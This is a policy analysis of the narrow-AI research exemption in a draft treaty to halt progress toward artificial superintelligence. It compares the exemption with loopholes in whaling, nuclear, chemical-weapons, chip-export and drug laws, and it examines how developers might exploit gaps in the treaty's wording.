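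Article VIII(2) repeats the permission but omits the phrase "toward ASI levels". It permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Suppose a drug company finds a technique that also makes small chatbots slightly better. Under the first paragraph, the company can argue that its research is unrestricted because small chatbots are nowhere near ASI. The permission in the second paragraph does not cover the research, because it advances general capabilities. The company would probably win, because the first paragraph defines what the treaty restricts. The drafters presumably meant the same thing both times and could fix the problem by stating the permission once.

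The same article restricts better training methods for general AI if they would "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed for ASI. But progress often comes in steps too small to count as dramatic on their own. Twenty improvements of 6 per cent each, for example, compound to more than a 3-fold gain.

Some permitted fields also overlap with restricted ones. The draft encourages materials science but restricts advances in making AI chips, and a model that searches for better insulating materials could contribute to both. An exemption should specify which rule has priority. Several other terms are almost as ambiguous.

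| Term in the draft | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Medical technology" | A model that finds tumours in scans | A general model that hospitals buy |
| "Safety evaluations" | Testing an existing model | Training a powerful new model in order to test it |
| "Industrial automation" | Software that controls one kind of machine | AI that can do most jobs in a factory and its offices |
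| "Robotics for specific tasks" | A robot that picks fruit | A general robot sold with a long list of tasks |

A division of the technical body sorts restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which states may not assist in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The controlled category is useful for tools whose status is in doubt, since officials can watch a project before deciding whether to stop it. But the draft has no rule for choosing between the two categories.

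The division must also answer researchers' questions about the boundary. A scientist could get a ruling before spending money on a project, much as a Japanese company can ask the tax authority about a scheme. The draft does not require the division to publish its answers. It should, so that other scientists could rely on them and other governments could object to them.

### Who decides

The Director-General answers to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once and can recall them at any time. Since the Council acts by consensus, either government can block a second term, but neither can recall the Director-General on its own. A Director-General who wants a second term therefore has a reason not to refuse either government too often.

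An exemption stands unless one of the two countries vetoes it, so a government that isn't paying attention has in effect agreed. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it, so an emergency restriction needs more support to survive than an exemption does. Emergency changes can cover the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that people may own without monitoring, and the boundary of restricted research. Cancelling an exemption appears to be an ordinary decision of the technical body, so the government whose laboratory benefits from the exemption could veto the cancellation.

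A cautious drafter would reverse these defaults. Exemptions would expire unless both countries renewed them, and emergency restrictions would remain until both agreed to lift them. Some harmless projects would stop because of unrelated disputes, but for anyone who expects ASI to cause extinction, that is better than letting dangerous projects continue.

The Director-General could also use the emergency power to grant permissions, because it applies whenever "inaction poses a security risk". In a pandemic, someone could argue that failing to permit a large vaccine model was such a risk. Thirty days is more than enough for a large cluster to finish a run above the ceiling, and the model would still exist after the permission lapsed. It would be safer to let the Director-General use this power only to tighten the rules.

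Before any run above the supervision limit begins, an American and a Chinese inspector at the training facility must both approve it in writing. Projects that already have the Director-General's permission would apparently need both signatures too, because the draft doesn't exempt them. It is also unclear whether a presumption of approval from the technical body would bind the two inspectors, who represent their governments.

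### A disputed application

A hypothetical research institute in Boston wants to find gene variants that improve memory. It plans to train a model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% over the ceiling. Most of the data are DNA sequences and measurements from brain cells. But the institute also wants the model to read the scientific literature and write its own analysis programs, so it includes 300 billion tokens of research papers and 200 billion tokens of code.

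The United States reports the plan to the technical body, submits the code and data, and requests an exemption for medical technology. China objects that the institute hopes to improve the memories of healthy people, and that this is enhancement, not medicine. The draft defines neither term. The Director-General can avoid the argument by deeming the project safe.

China then argues that the project advances general cognitive capabilities. Its lawyers might point out that the project aims to raise human intelligence and that the draft never specifies whose capabilities it means. This argument is weak because the article is plainly about preventing ASI, but a treaty meant to permit enhancement tools should add "of AI systems".

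China's better argument is that the model could well acquire some general skill with language from the research papers. They make up only 3 per cent of the training data, but that is 300 billion tokens, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The institute replies that existing chatbots are far better at everything except genetics, so its model would advance nothing. Both sides are right, because a model can have some general skill with language and still be far worse than existing chatbots.

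The institute has also invented a technique, not yet on the whitelist, for linking DNA and text inside the network. If the technical body adds it, companies that make chatbots can use it in their supervised runs too, because the draft does not restrict approved techniques to particular fields. Approving each technique only for named kinds of data would avoid this.

Even if the Director-General approves both the technique and the exemption, and China does not use its veto, the Chinese inspector can still withhold a signature without giving a reason or meeting a deadline. The United States can raise a formal concern, which China must acknowledge within 36 hours and address within 5 days. If that fails, the dispute goes to the Executive Council, which can do nothing without China's agreement. The institute has no right of appeal.

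China might then approve the Boston project in exchange for the United States dropping its objections to a Chinese one. Both projects could be harmless, but nobody would have decided that on the evidence. Such a trade is probably the most likely way for a licensing system with two vetoes to let a general model through.

A good examiner could find a better solution. The institute could leave out the papers and the code and use an existing chatbot for those jobs, which the draft allows. If it also cut the biological data to 8 trillion tokens, the run would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP and would need neither the new technique nor an exemption from the ceiling. The model might be slightly worse at genetics, but it would be much narrower. The draft lets inspectors "require modifications" like these instead of refusing, whereas a fixed list of applications could only admit or exclude the project as it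 stood.

### Pressure on the committee

In the online discussion of the draft, Benson-Tilsen summarised the research rules as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it. He had no better idea and was glad to see a serious attempt at a ban. But he expected a lot of pressure for weaker restrictions, and thought a committee that gave in could easily pretend it had drawn a good boundary. He asked for examples of institutions that had developed unclear policies well despite such pressure.

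Aaron Scher, replying for the drafters, gave no examples but thought it reasonably likely that the unsettled details of Article VIII would be the next big project. However, Scher's June 2026 paper is about how to verify restrictions on research, and it treats which research to restrict as "out of scope". By September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team had not settled the boundary in its research reports or on the *MIRI TGT Blog*. The exemption in the most detailed draft treaty therefore still depends on a boundary that has not been worked out.

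Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement can resist short-term pressure because any weakening requires consensus on the Executive Council. This is true of formal amendments but less true of exemptions and additions to the whitelist, which do not need the Council's active approval. A committee would most likely give way on these. Consensus also offers no protection if both governments want the same relaxation, perhaps because their companies are asking for it.

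Officials will also face pressure to refuse permission. Finke points out that some groups may spend money to keep restrictions in place even after safe development becomes possible. The draft lets companies keep selling their existing models, and those companies would benefit whenever officials refused a competitor permission to train a new one.

Secrecy would make bad decisions harder to notice. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, but it has no duty to explain an exemption to the other parties or the public. Publishing the reasons and test results, with trade secrets removed, would help. Because a measured error rate is harder to fake than a well-written policy, the parties could also have an outside team occasionally submit a general system disguised as a research tool and publish how often the committee approved one.

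A numerical rule would also be harder to weaken quietly. Scher's illustrative rule would require that code make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. The Boston model would meet the first condition with 2 per cent, but its dataset is so large that this is still 200 billion tokens of code, so a limit on the total amount would be better than a percentage. The second condition relies on tests that can show what a model can do but, as Scher acknowledges, cannot currently establish the upper limit of its abilities.

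Vague criteria could also be hard to defend in American courts. In September 2025 the MIRI team published a paper on how the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment might constrain the licensing of models and the classification of research. A treaty that forbids people to teach or publish certain ideas would surely face a First Amendment challenge. The government could probably defend a published test more easily than an official's unexplained view that one project was safe and another was not.

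### Changing the rules over time

Even a well-drawn boundary will become outdated. Under the draft, the technical body tests models from supervised runs and uses the results to propose changes, and a review conference meets every three years. If algorithms kept improving 10-fold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall 1,000-fold between conferences. A research ban should slow that improvement, but the technical body would still have to make most adjustments itself.

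The draft is unclear about how the body would adjust the boundary of restricted research. Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but Article III omits Article VIII from its list of provisions whose technical details the body may propose to change. It mentions Article VIII only in the paragraph on emergencies. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a government that disliked a new restriction could use it to argue that the body had exceeded its powers.

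The parties also need to decide when to permit more. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have had a record of success over many years and experts agree that their methods would work on ASI. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a treaty, and rates progress in safety research and preparation highest for tracking the actual risk but only medium for verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it hardly tracks the risk. An absence of AI accidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause an accident.

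If a hundred biology tools approved under the exemption ran for years without an accident, that would be a good reason to approve similar tools more quickly, but only weak evidence that a more general research assistant would be safe.

Finke recommends settling the exact conditions later. The initial agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely continue. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An exemption could begin similarly, with a short list of well-understood applications and licences for everything else. After a few hundred decisions, the technical body would know which questions best separated narrow tools from general ones, and the parties could turn those into rules.

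Finke's default is risky for a halt, however, because the restrictions end if the parties cannot agree to extend them. The same default is cautious for an exemption, because if the parties disagree, the permission ends and the ban stays in place.

If a licence covered only training, its expiry would achieve little, because the model would already exist. The licence should also control who may hold the weights and where the model may run. Scher discusses making AI chips run only approved models, which would let officials withdraw a tool by removing it from the approved list. This would work only on monitored chips, and Scher notes that the closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

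## What exemptions in earlier agreements show

Governments have been writing exemptions into bans for almost ninety years. Some exemptions let through much of what the ban was meant to stop, and a few worked well. The rules on whaling, nuclear explosives, chemical weapons, computer chips and recreational drugs have all existed long enough to show how people used gaps in them and how long those gaps took to close.

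### Scientific whaling

The 1946 whaling convention lets each member government give its own nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Under Article VIII, the government sets the number of whales and the other conditions as it "thinks fit", and whaling under a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The whalers may sell the meat.

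The clause became important after the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, so the ban did not bind it. It withdrew the objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The yearly figures in the Commission's *Total Catches* add up to 17,637 whales killed under Japanese research permits before Japan left the convention in 2019.

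| Programme | Years | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Antarctic programme (JARPA) | 1987–2005 | 300 minke whales, later 400 | 6,816 |
| Second Antarctic programme (JARPA II) | 2005–2014 | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales | 3,911 |
| Third Antarctic programme (NEWREP-A) | 2015–2019 | 333 minke whales | 1,337 |
| North Pacific programmes | 1994–2019 | 100 whales at first, later up to 380 | 5,573 |

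Japan used this loophole openly. It reported its permits, and the Commission's scientists reviewed its plans. The Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese foundation that ran the programmes, says a major focus of them was gathering data for future commercial whaling. The exempted activity was therefore partly preparation for the banned one, and advocates of a halt fear the same from an exemption for AI research. Japan had a better excuse than an AI laboratory would, since the convention's founders wanted to manage whaling, not end it.

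Australia sued Japan in May 2010. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), the judges ruled against Japan's second Antarctic whaling programme by twelve votes to four, about 26 years after the first research hunt. Australia had asked them to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and avoiding harm to whale stocks. The judges declined, offered no definition of their own, and instead assessed whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

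Under this test, the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Officials may also have wanted whale meat, but the test didn't depend on their private motives. The judges didn't have to decide whether the research was important or whether Japan had chosen the best method. Japan could sell meat to fund the work as long as it didn't kill extra whales to raise more money.

The programme failed mostly because its catch targets and actual catches did not fit its research aims. Japan had doubled the target for minke whales and added fin and humpback whales, although the new aims largely overlapped with the old ones. It had not studied whether biopsies or satellite tags could replace some of the killing. By Japan's own calculations, the target of 50 fin whales a year was too low to answer the research questions, and its whalers killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven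 seasons. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, yet Japan kept the same aims and targets and said the smaller catches still gave useful results. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither about its objectives.

The ruling stopped the Antarctic hunt for one season. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) instructed scientific reviewers to address the Court's questions and asked governments to issue no more permits until the Commission had considered each review. Japan proposed a third programme anyway. Reviewers found that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales, according to *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* on the law blog Legal Planet. In October 2015 the Government of Japan (2015) excluded disputes about living marine resources from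 the Court's jurisdiction. Its whalers killed 335 minke whales the following season, far below the old target but more than in any of the four seasons before the ruling took effect.

In 2016 the Commission declared that research permits would need its approval, but it had no means of enforcing this, as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* pointed out. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, under the plan in the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). Its whalers killed 307 whales in 2020, about half as many as in the last full year of research whaling.

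The Court's test would suit an AI treaty because an examiner could apply it without defining "research" or "narrow". The examiner might ask why a protein model needs computer code in its training data, why it is ten times the size of the previous one, and whether the developer has tried anything smaller. But much of the evidence against Japan came from years of hunting. An examiner who has to decide before a training run starts can judge only the design, and a developer with good advisers can make a design look reasonable.

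### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Canada gave India a research reactor, CIRUS, as aid under the *Agreement on the Canada-India Colombo Plan Atomic Reactor Project* (1956), which limited the reactor's use to peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, also for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier got India to agree that "peaceful purposes" ruled out explosives. According to a declassified memo from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the terms for the reactor's fuel were that India's Atomic Energy Commission would inspect itself, with a joint audit if Canada asked for one.

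On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from fuel from the CIRUS reactor, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The label was less absurd than it sounds today, because the Soviet Union and the United States had both tried using nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging reservoirs and freeing natural gas. But a device that can dig a reservoir can also destroy a city, so India now had the ability its suppliers had hoped to withhold.

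The suppliers had seen the gap years before the test. Canada learned in 1968 that India might be developing a device. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. India disagreed, and nobody had the authority to settle the question. India exploited this ambiguity fairly openly. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear policy.

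After India's test, seven exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the conditions for nuclear exports. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* explains that a committee of exporters had adopted three conditions in the early 1970s. A buyer had to promise not to use the goods for any explosive, accept international inspection, and impose the same conditions if it resold them. The seven countries included France, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could have undercut the other exporters. The members approved their guidelines in 1975 and made them public in 1978.

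According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a US official thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons by itself. The guidelines were also voluntary, and the Group later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation.

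Diplomats closed the gap in the treaties much more slowly. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", but India never joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, which China wanted to exempt until late in the negotiations. That treaty came 22 years after India's test, and it has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and India, have not done so.

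A drafter can learn from this that two uses of the same object need the same rule. A general model sold as a chemistry assistant is still a general model, just as India's device was still a bomb. But the negotiators could ban peaceful explosions entirely because the explosions had never been very useful. A protein predictor is a different object from a chatbot and is very useful, so abolishing the exemption for narrow AI would mean giving up far more.

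The supplier controls also worked partly because India needed a reactor and heavy water from abroad, and both were hard to get. If one country shares the weights of a permitted model with another, the recipient can copy them in minutes, and a condition on resale has little effect once the weights leak. A laboratory could also retrain a permitted model without anyone outside noticing, whereas foreign governments can detect a nuclear test with seismometers.

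### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government could therefore not keep fifty tonnes of nerve agent for "medical research", even if its officials seemed sincere. The Court applied a similar test to whaling two decades after the treaty was drafted.

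Chemists can't escape a purpose-based ban by inventing a new molecule, but inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for. The convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check. The first schedule covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, but a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them.

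The lists guide inspectors but do not define the ban. Chlorine is absent from all of them because industry uses it in enormous amounts, but attackers who dropped it on Syrian towns still used a chemical weapon.

The lists did fall behind. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the weapons programme, revealed their existence in 1992, shortly before countries began signing the convention, but the lists omitted them. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to list Novichok agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

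Because the treaty defined its ban by purpose, using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, and the Salisbury attack broke the treaty rather than exploiting a loophole. The gap in the lists meant only that members had no routine duty to declare these agents. If the lists had defined the ban, anyone could have legally stockpiled Novichoks until 2020.

The convention's main loophole was in its list of permitted purposes, which includes law enforcement, a term that probably seemed harmless to most of the drafters. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the convention allowed police to use such chemicals. In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, its members voted, over Russia's opposition, that it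 did not allow police to use them in aerosol form.

An AI treaty could use the same structure, with a broad ban on work toward ASI and a separate list of methods and model types for inspectors to watch. The ban would then cover work toward ASI that used a new training method, even if nobody had listed that method. A treaty could also adapt the phrase about types and quantities by exempting a model only if the kind of data and the amount of compute were consistent with its declared task. For example, a chemistry tool trained on a large sample of the internet would not qualify for the exemption.

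The comparison is weakest on quantity. The convention can sensibly ignore small amounts of nerve agent because a hundred grams, though dangerous, isn't an arsenal. But anyone with one copy of a model can make a million more. Chemists can also identify a molecule reliably with a laboratory instrument, and its properties don't change. Examiners have no comparable instrument for measuring a model's abilities, which its owner can change with further training.

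### American limits on chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule applied only to chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

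The rule had no written exemption, but in effect it exempted every chip below either limit. About a month later, in November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with the same processing score but with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia advertised it as meeting the government's test. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed in early 2023.

Slower links make it harder to combine thousands of chips for one training run, but engineers can write software that avoids much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times MIRI's proposed ceiling.

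The department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also began to count the score per square millimetre, because a buyer might replace one big chip with several small ones. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if this density was at least 5.92, and some chips below these limits required a notice to the government. In December Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the new line, she would control it "the very next day".

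Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. Its score was 2,368, against a cut-off of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, against a cut-off of 3.2. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored it to 900. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which made the chip very good at inference. The government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025, about sixteen months after Raimondo's warning, and it agreed to grant them that summer.

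| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

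The 2022 rule failed mainly because it covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so a company could escape by reducing whichever property its customers would miss least. A treaty built on Aguirre's three properties would have the same weakness. The 2023 rule was better because it measured processing power directly, but the H20 shows that a company will also design chips to stay within a better limit, and will improve whatever the rule doesn't measure.

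The Commerce Department acted faster than a treaty body could because it didn't need consent from China or Nvidia. It also had an easier target than an AI treaty would, since Nvidia takes months to manufacture and ship each chip, while a developer can change the plan for a training run in an afternoon in response to a new limit. Even so, the revision did nothing about the A800s and H800s already in Chinese data centres.

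### Britain's ban on psychoactive substances

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans drugs by listing them, individually or by chemical family. Around 2009, shops and websites began selling mephedrone, a stimulant not on the list. The government banned it in April 2010, and in July it had to ban naphyrone, which sellers were offering as a replacement. From 2011, ministers could ban a drug for up to a year while experts studied it. But the European Union's drug agency counted 101 new substances in 2014, too many for any committee to keep up with.

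The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the approach by prohibiting the supply, for human consumption, of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" and then listing exemptions. These include alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines, as well as drugs that the older law already controls. The Act also exempts scientific research, but only if an ethics review body has approved it. A researcher therefore can't qualify just by describing the work as science, whereas a Japanese whaler could with a permit from Japan's own government.

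Sellers could no longer avoid the law by changing a drug's molecule, so defendants turned to the exemptions. In August 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because hospitals use it as an anaesthetic and medicines are exempt. Within a few months, the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters intended for parties were not medicines. The government put nitrous oxide under the older law in November 2023.

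A Home Office review in 2018 found that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops and that use had fallen among the general population. But street dealers had taken over some of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The Act closed the loophole quite well, but people who were willing to break the law carried on, and better wording can't achieve much more than that.

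MIRI's ceiling on training runs works in a similar way, so the technical body wouldn't have to identify each new dangerous system before its makers finished it. The drawback, as the nitrous oxide cases show, is that the whole dispute moves to the exceptions. "Medicine" is a fairly well-understood word in English law, yet it led to disputes within about fifteen months, and "medical AI" would probably lead to more.

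British courts can also settle such a dispute for the whole country, and the police can seize the canisters. A treaty has no police, and its most powerful members may be the ones claiming the exemption. A model also doesn't run out, unlike a bad batch of drugs.

### Repairing a rule in time

All five cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so exemptions probably fail less often than these cases suggest. The cases are better evidence of how long it takes to fix a flawed exemption.

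| Gap | First clear use or warning | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research permits for whaling | 1987 | Court ruling, March 2014 | About 26 years |
| "Peaceful" nuclear explosions | May 1974 | Public supplier guidelines, 1978; test-ban text, 1996 | 4 years; 22 years |
| Novichoks missing from the schedules | Disclosed 1992; used March 2018 | Listing in effect, June 2020 | Almost 28 years; 27 months |
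| Aerosols for law enforcement | October 2002 | Members' decision, December 2021 | 19 years |
| Chips just below one of two limits | November 2022 | Revised rule, October 2023 | 11 months |
| New drugs outside the British lists | About 2009 | Psychoactive Substances Act in force, May 2016 | About 7 years |
| Nitrous oxide as an exempt medicine | August 2017 | Court of Appeal ruling, 2017 | A few months |

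Loopholes were closed fastest when one authority could bind the people using them, and slowest when many governments had to agree, often including the one that benefited. Even the chip revision's pace would be slow for AI. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold improvement a year, and without a research ban to slow it, developers would get about eight times as much from the same compute after 11 months, and almost 180 times as much after 27.

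Some draft agreements allow restrictions to be changed quickly. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thirty-day emergency power as MIRI's agreement, but a fifteen-member council would decide whether to keep the change, by simple majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. No single government could then block a restriction, although the two vetoes in MIRI's agreement are probably more realistic.

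Majority voting is not enough by itself to enforce the limits of an exemption. The Whaling Commission outvoted Japan, but Japan ignored the resolutions, removed the subject from the Court's jurisdiction and then left the Commission, all of which was legal. An AI treaty could make the exemption conditional on accepting outside review, so that a government that rejected the reviewers would lose its permits. This condition couldn't prevent withdrawal, but a government that wanted to keep its medical models running would have a reason to stay.

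The most effective wording depended on facts an outsider could check, such as how many whales a study needed or how many tonnes of a chemical a factory held. Labels such as "peaceful" or "law enforcement" let whoever used the exemption decide what it meant. A drafter could combine the better features of these agreements by exempting an AI model only while its data, size and training methods are reasonable for a declared task. Someone other than the developer's own government would judge whether they are. Everything else above the compute limit would remain banned, even if the treaty did not list it.

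## Looking for ways through the wording

An exemption would be stronger than most earlier ones if it depended on a declared task and outsiders judged whether the data, size and methods suited that task. It would still leave gaps, even if every government and company obeyed every word of the treaty. MIRI's draft is a good place to look for these gaps because it is detailed enough for legal analysis.

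### Broad tasks declared as narrow ones

Some tasks sound specific but need many abilities. Predicting text is the familiar example. Writing code is another, because a programmer has to understand the request, plan the program and know something about its subject. Training on code also improves skills that have little to do with programming. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere compared language models trained with and without code, and found that including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent.

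"Scientific reasoning" is the label most likely to persuade a sympathetic examiner. In 2022 Meta trained a model called Galactica on scientific papers, reference works and some code, with almost no general web text. It beat two larger general models of the time on BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests. Galactica had 120 billion weights and was trained on about 450 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would allow under supervision. Its makers could have honestly declared a scientific task, used only scientific data and still produced a fairly general model.

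Honest developers also have a reason to ask for broader data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating three or more unrelated averages, such as rainfall, wheat prices and goals per match. Adjusting each estimate using the others gives a smaller total error, on average, than estimating each one separately. The result doesn't account for the computing required or the danger of bad data, so it doesn't prove that general models are always better. But it does mean that an examiner can't treat every request for broader data as a trick.

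The best fix is to define a task by its inputs, outputs and scoring rule rather than its name. The clause might read, "An exempt system accepts only listed types of input, produces output in a fixed format, and is scored against measurements from one field. General text and general program code are not permitted outputs." A protein-structure predictor would qualify, since it takes in sequences, outputs coordinates and can be scored against structures measured in a laboratory. A text predictor, a coding assistant and Galactica would not qualify.

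This clause would wrongly ban a tool that describes X-rays in words and one that writes instructions for a laboratory robot. Drafters could allow some of these tools by listing small formal languages, such as chemical formulas, as permitted outputs, as long as nobody can write arbitrary programs in them. Computer scientists can usually tell whether a language meets that condition. Tools that prove mathematical theorems would often not qualify, because modern proof languages are also programming languages.

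Developers must submit their code and data before starting any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would notice this gap in time. Nobody reviews smaller runs. Since 2022, better methods have probably made it possible to train a model of Galactica's quality below the limit, though such a model is weak by today's standards.

### Methods that transfer

A specialised tool can be harmless while the method behind it improves general AI. The transformer is the best-documented example. In 2014, researchers working with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were trying to improve English-to-French translation. For each French word it produced, their network went back over the English sentence and gave more weight to the most relevant words. They called this attention. In 2017, a team at Google built a translation network almost entirely out of attention and named it the transformer.

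A year later OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model, the ancestor of ChatGPT. In 2020 Google DeepMind used a heavily modified version in AlphaFold 2. The method began in a specialised translator, then spread to general models and from them, or at least alongside them, to the best-known narrow tool in science.

A research ban would have had trouble stopping this. The largest translation model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold for MIRI's supervision. The team could truthfully have called its work research on a specific application. It also tried the method on English grammar and planned to try it on images, sound and video, which hinted that the method was more general. Officials could have stopped the transformer in 2017 only by forbidding the publication of a better translator because of these hints, and attention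 in 2014 only by forbidding research on better machine translation altogether.

The transformer is one example, and another dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make ChatGPT helpful. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden innovations like the transformer partly because these may come with little warning, whereas steady progress would show that the agreement was becoming unstable.

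A treaty could require that "a method developed under an exemption may be used only with the kinds of data named in it, and may not be published until the technical body has found that it does not materially improve general models." This test could require little compute. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage showed at 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about a second. A small trial would therefore have detected the transformer's advantage, but it would miss any method whose advantage appears only in large models.

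This rule would delay a lot of ordinary science, and some useful methods would stay secret permanently because they also improved chatbots. In those cases, biologists couldn't check or build on one another's work. If the rule had existed in 2017, AlphaFold 2 might have come much later.

Officials would notice a published method immediately. In the year between the transformer and GPT, they would have had time to lower a compute limit, but they could not have withdrawn the idea. A fix for this gap therefore has to work before publication to have much effect.

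### Approved tools joined together

Several narrow systems might do something general when a program coordinates them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that in theory this must be possible, because any computation is a combination of very simple operations. The circuits in a computer chip each do one trivial job, and together they can run any program. Taken literally, a treaty that banned combining narrow systems would ban computers.

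In practice, whether a combination of narrow tools becomes general depends mostly on what coordinates them. Suppose a drug company has approved tools for predicting protein shapes, planning chemical reactions and controlling a laboratory robot, and an engineer writes a program that passes results from one to the next. The company now has an automated drug laboratory, but it still can't draft a contract or debug a website. If a chatbot instead interprets any request and chooses the tools, the combination is general, but mainly because the chatbot already was. Microsoft researchers built a system like this in 2023, with ChatGPT choosing among specialised models from a public website.

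Developers can also merge models into a single network. In 2024, researchers at Meta made copies of a general model, Llama 2, and trained them separately on mathematics, programming and encyclopaedia articles. They then merged the copies and trained the result a little more, so that it learned which part to use for each token. The merged model was good at all three subjects. But every copy started as a general model, so this is poor evidence that someone could make a chatbot by merging a protein model with a weather model.

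MIRI's draft handles systems built from several models badly. It defines a training run as a process that optimises "an AI's parameters", so three parts that a developer trains separately seem to count as three runs. If each takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, all three stay below the ceiling, although together they took 2.7 × 10^24. A hand-written program that coordinates them involves no training run, and the whitelist does not cover it, because the draft's definition of methods excludes those that do not change a model's weights. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues want to restrict advances in inference too, but the examples in Article VIII mention training methods and chips. A government could still argue that a powerful coordinator "would materially advance toward ASI", but the outcome would then depend on how that phrase is interpreted.

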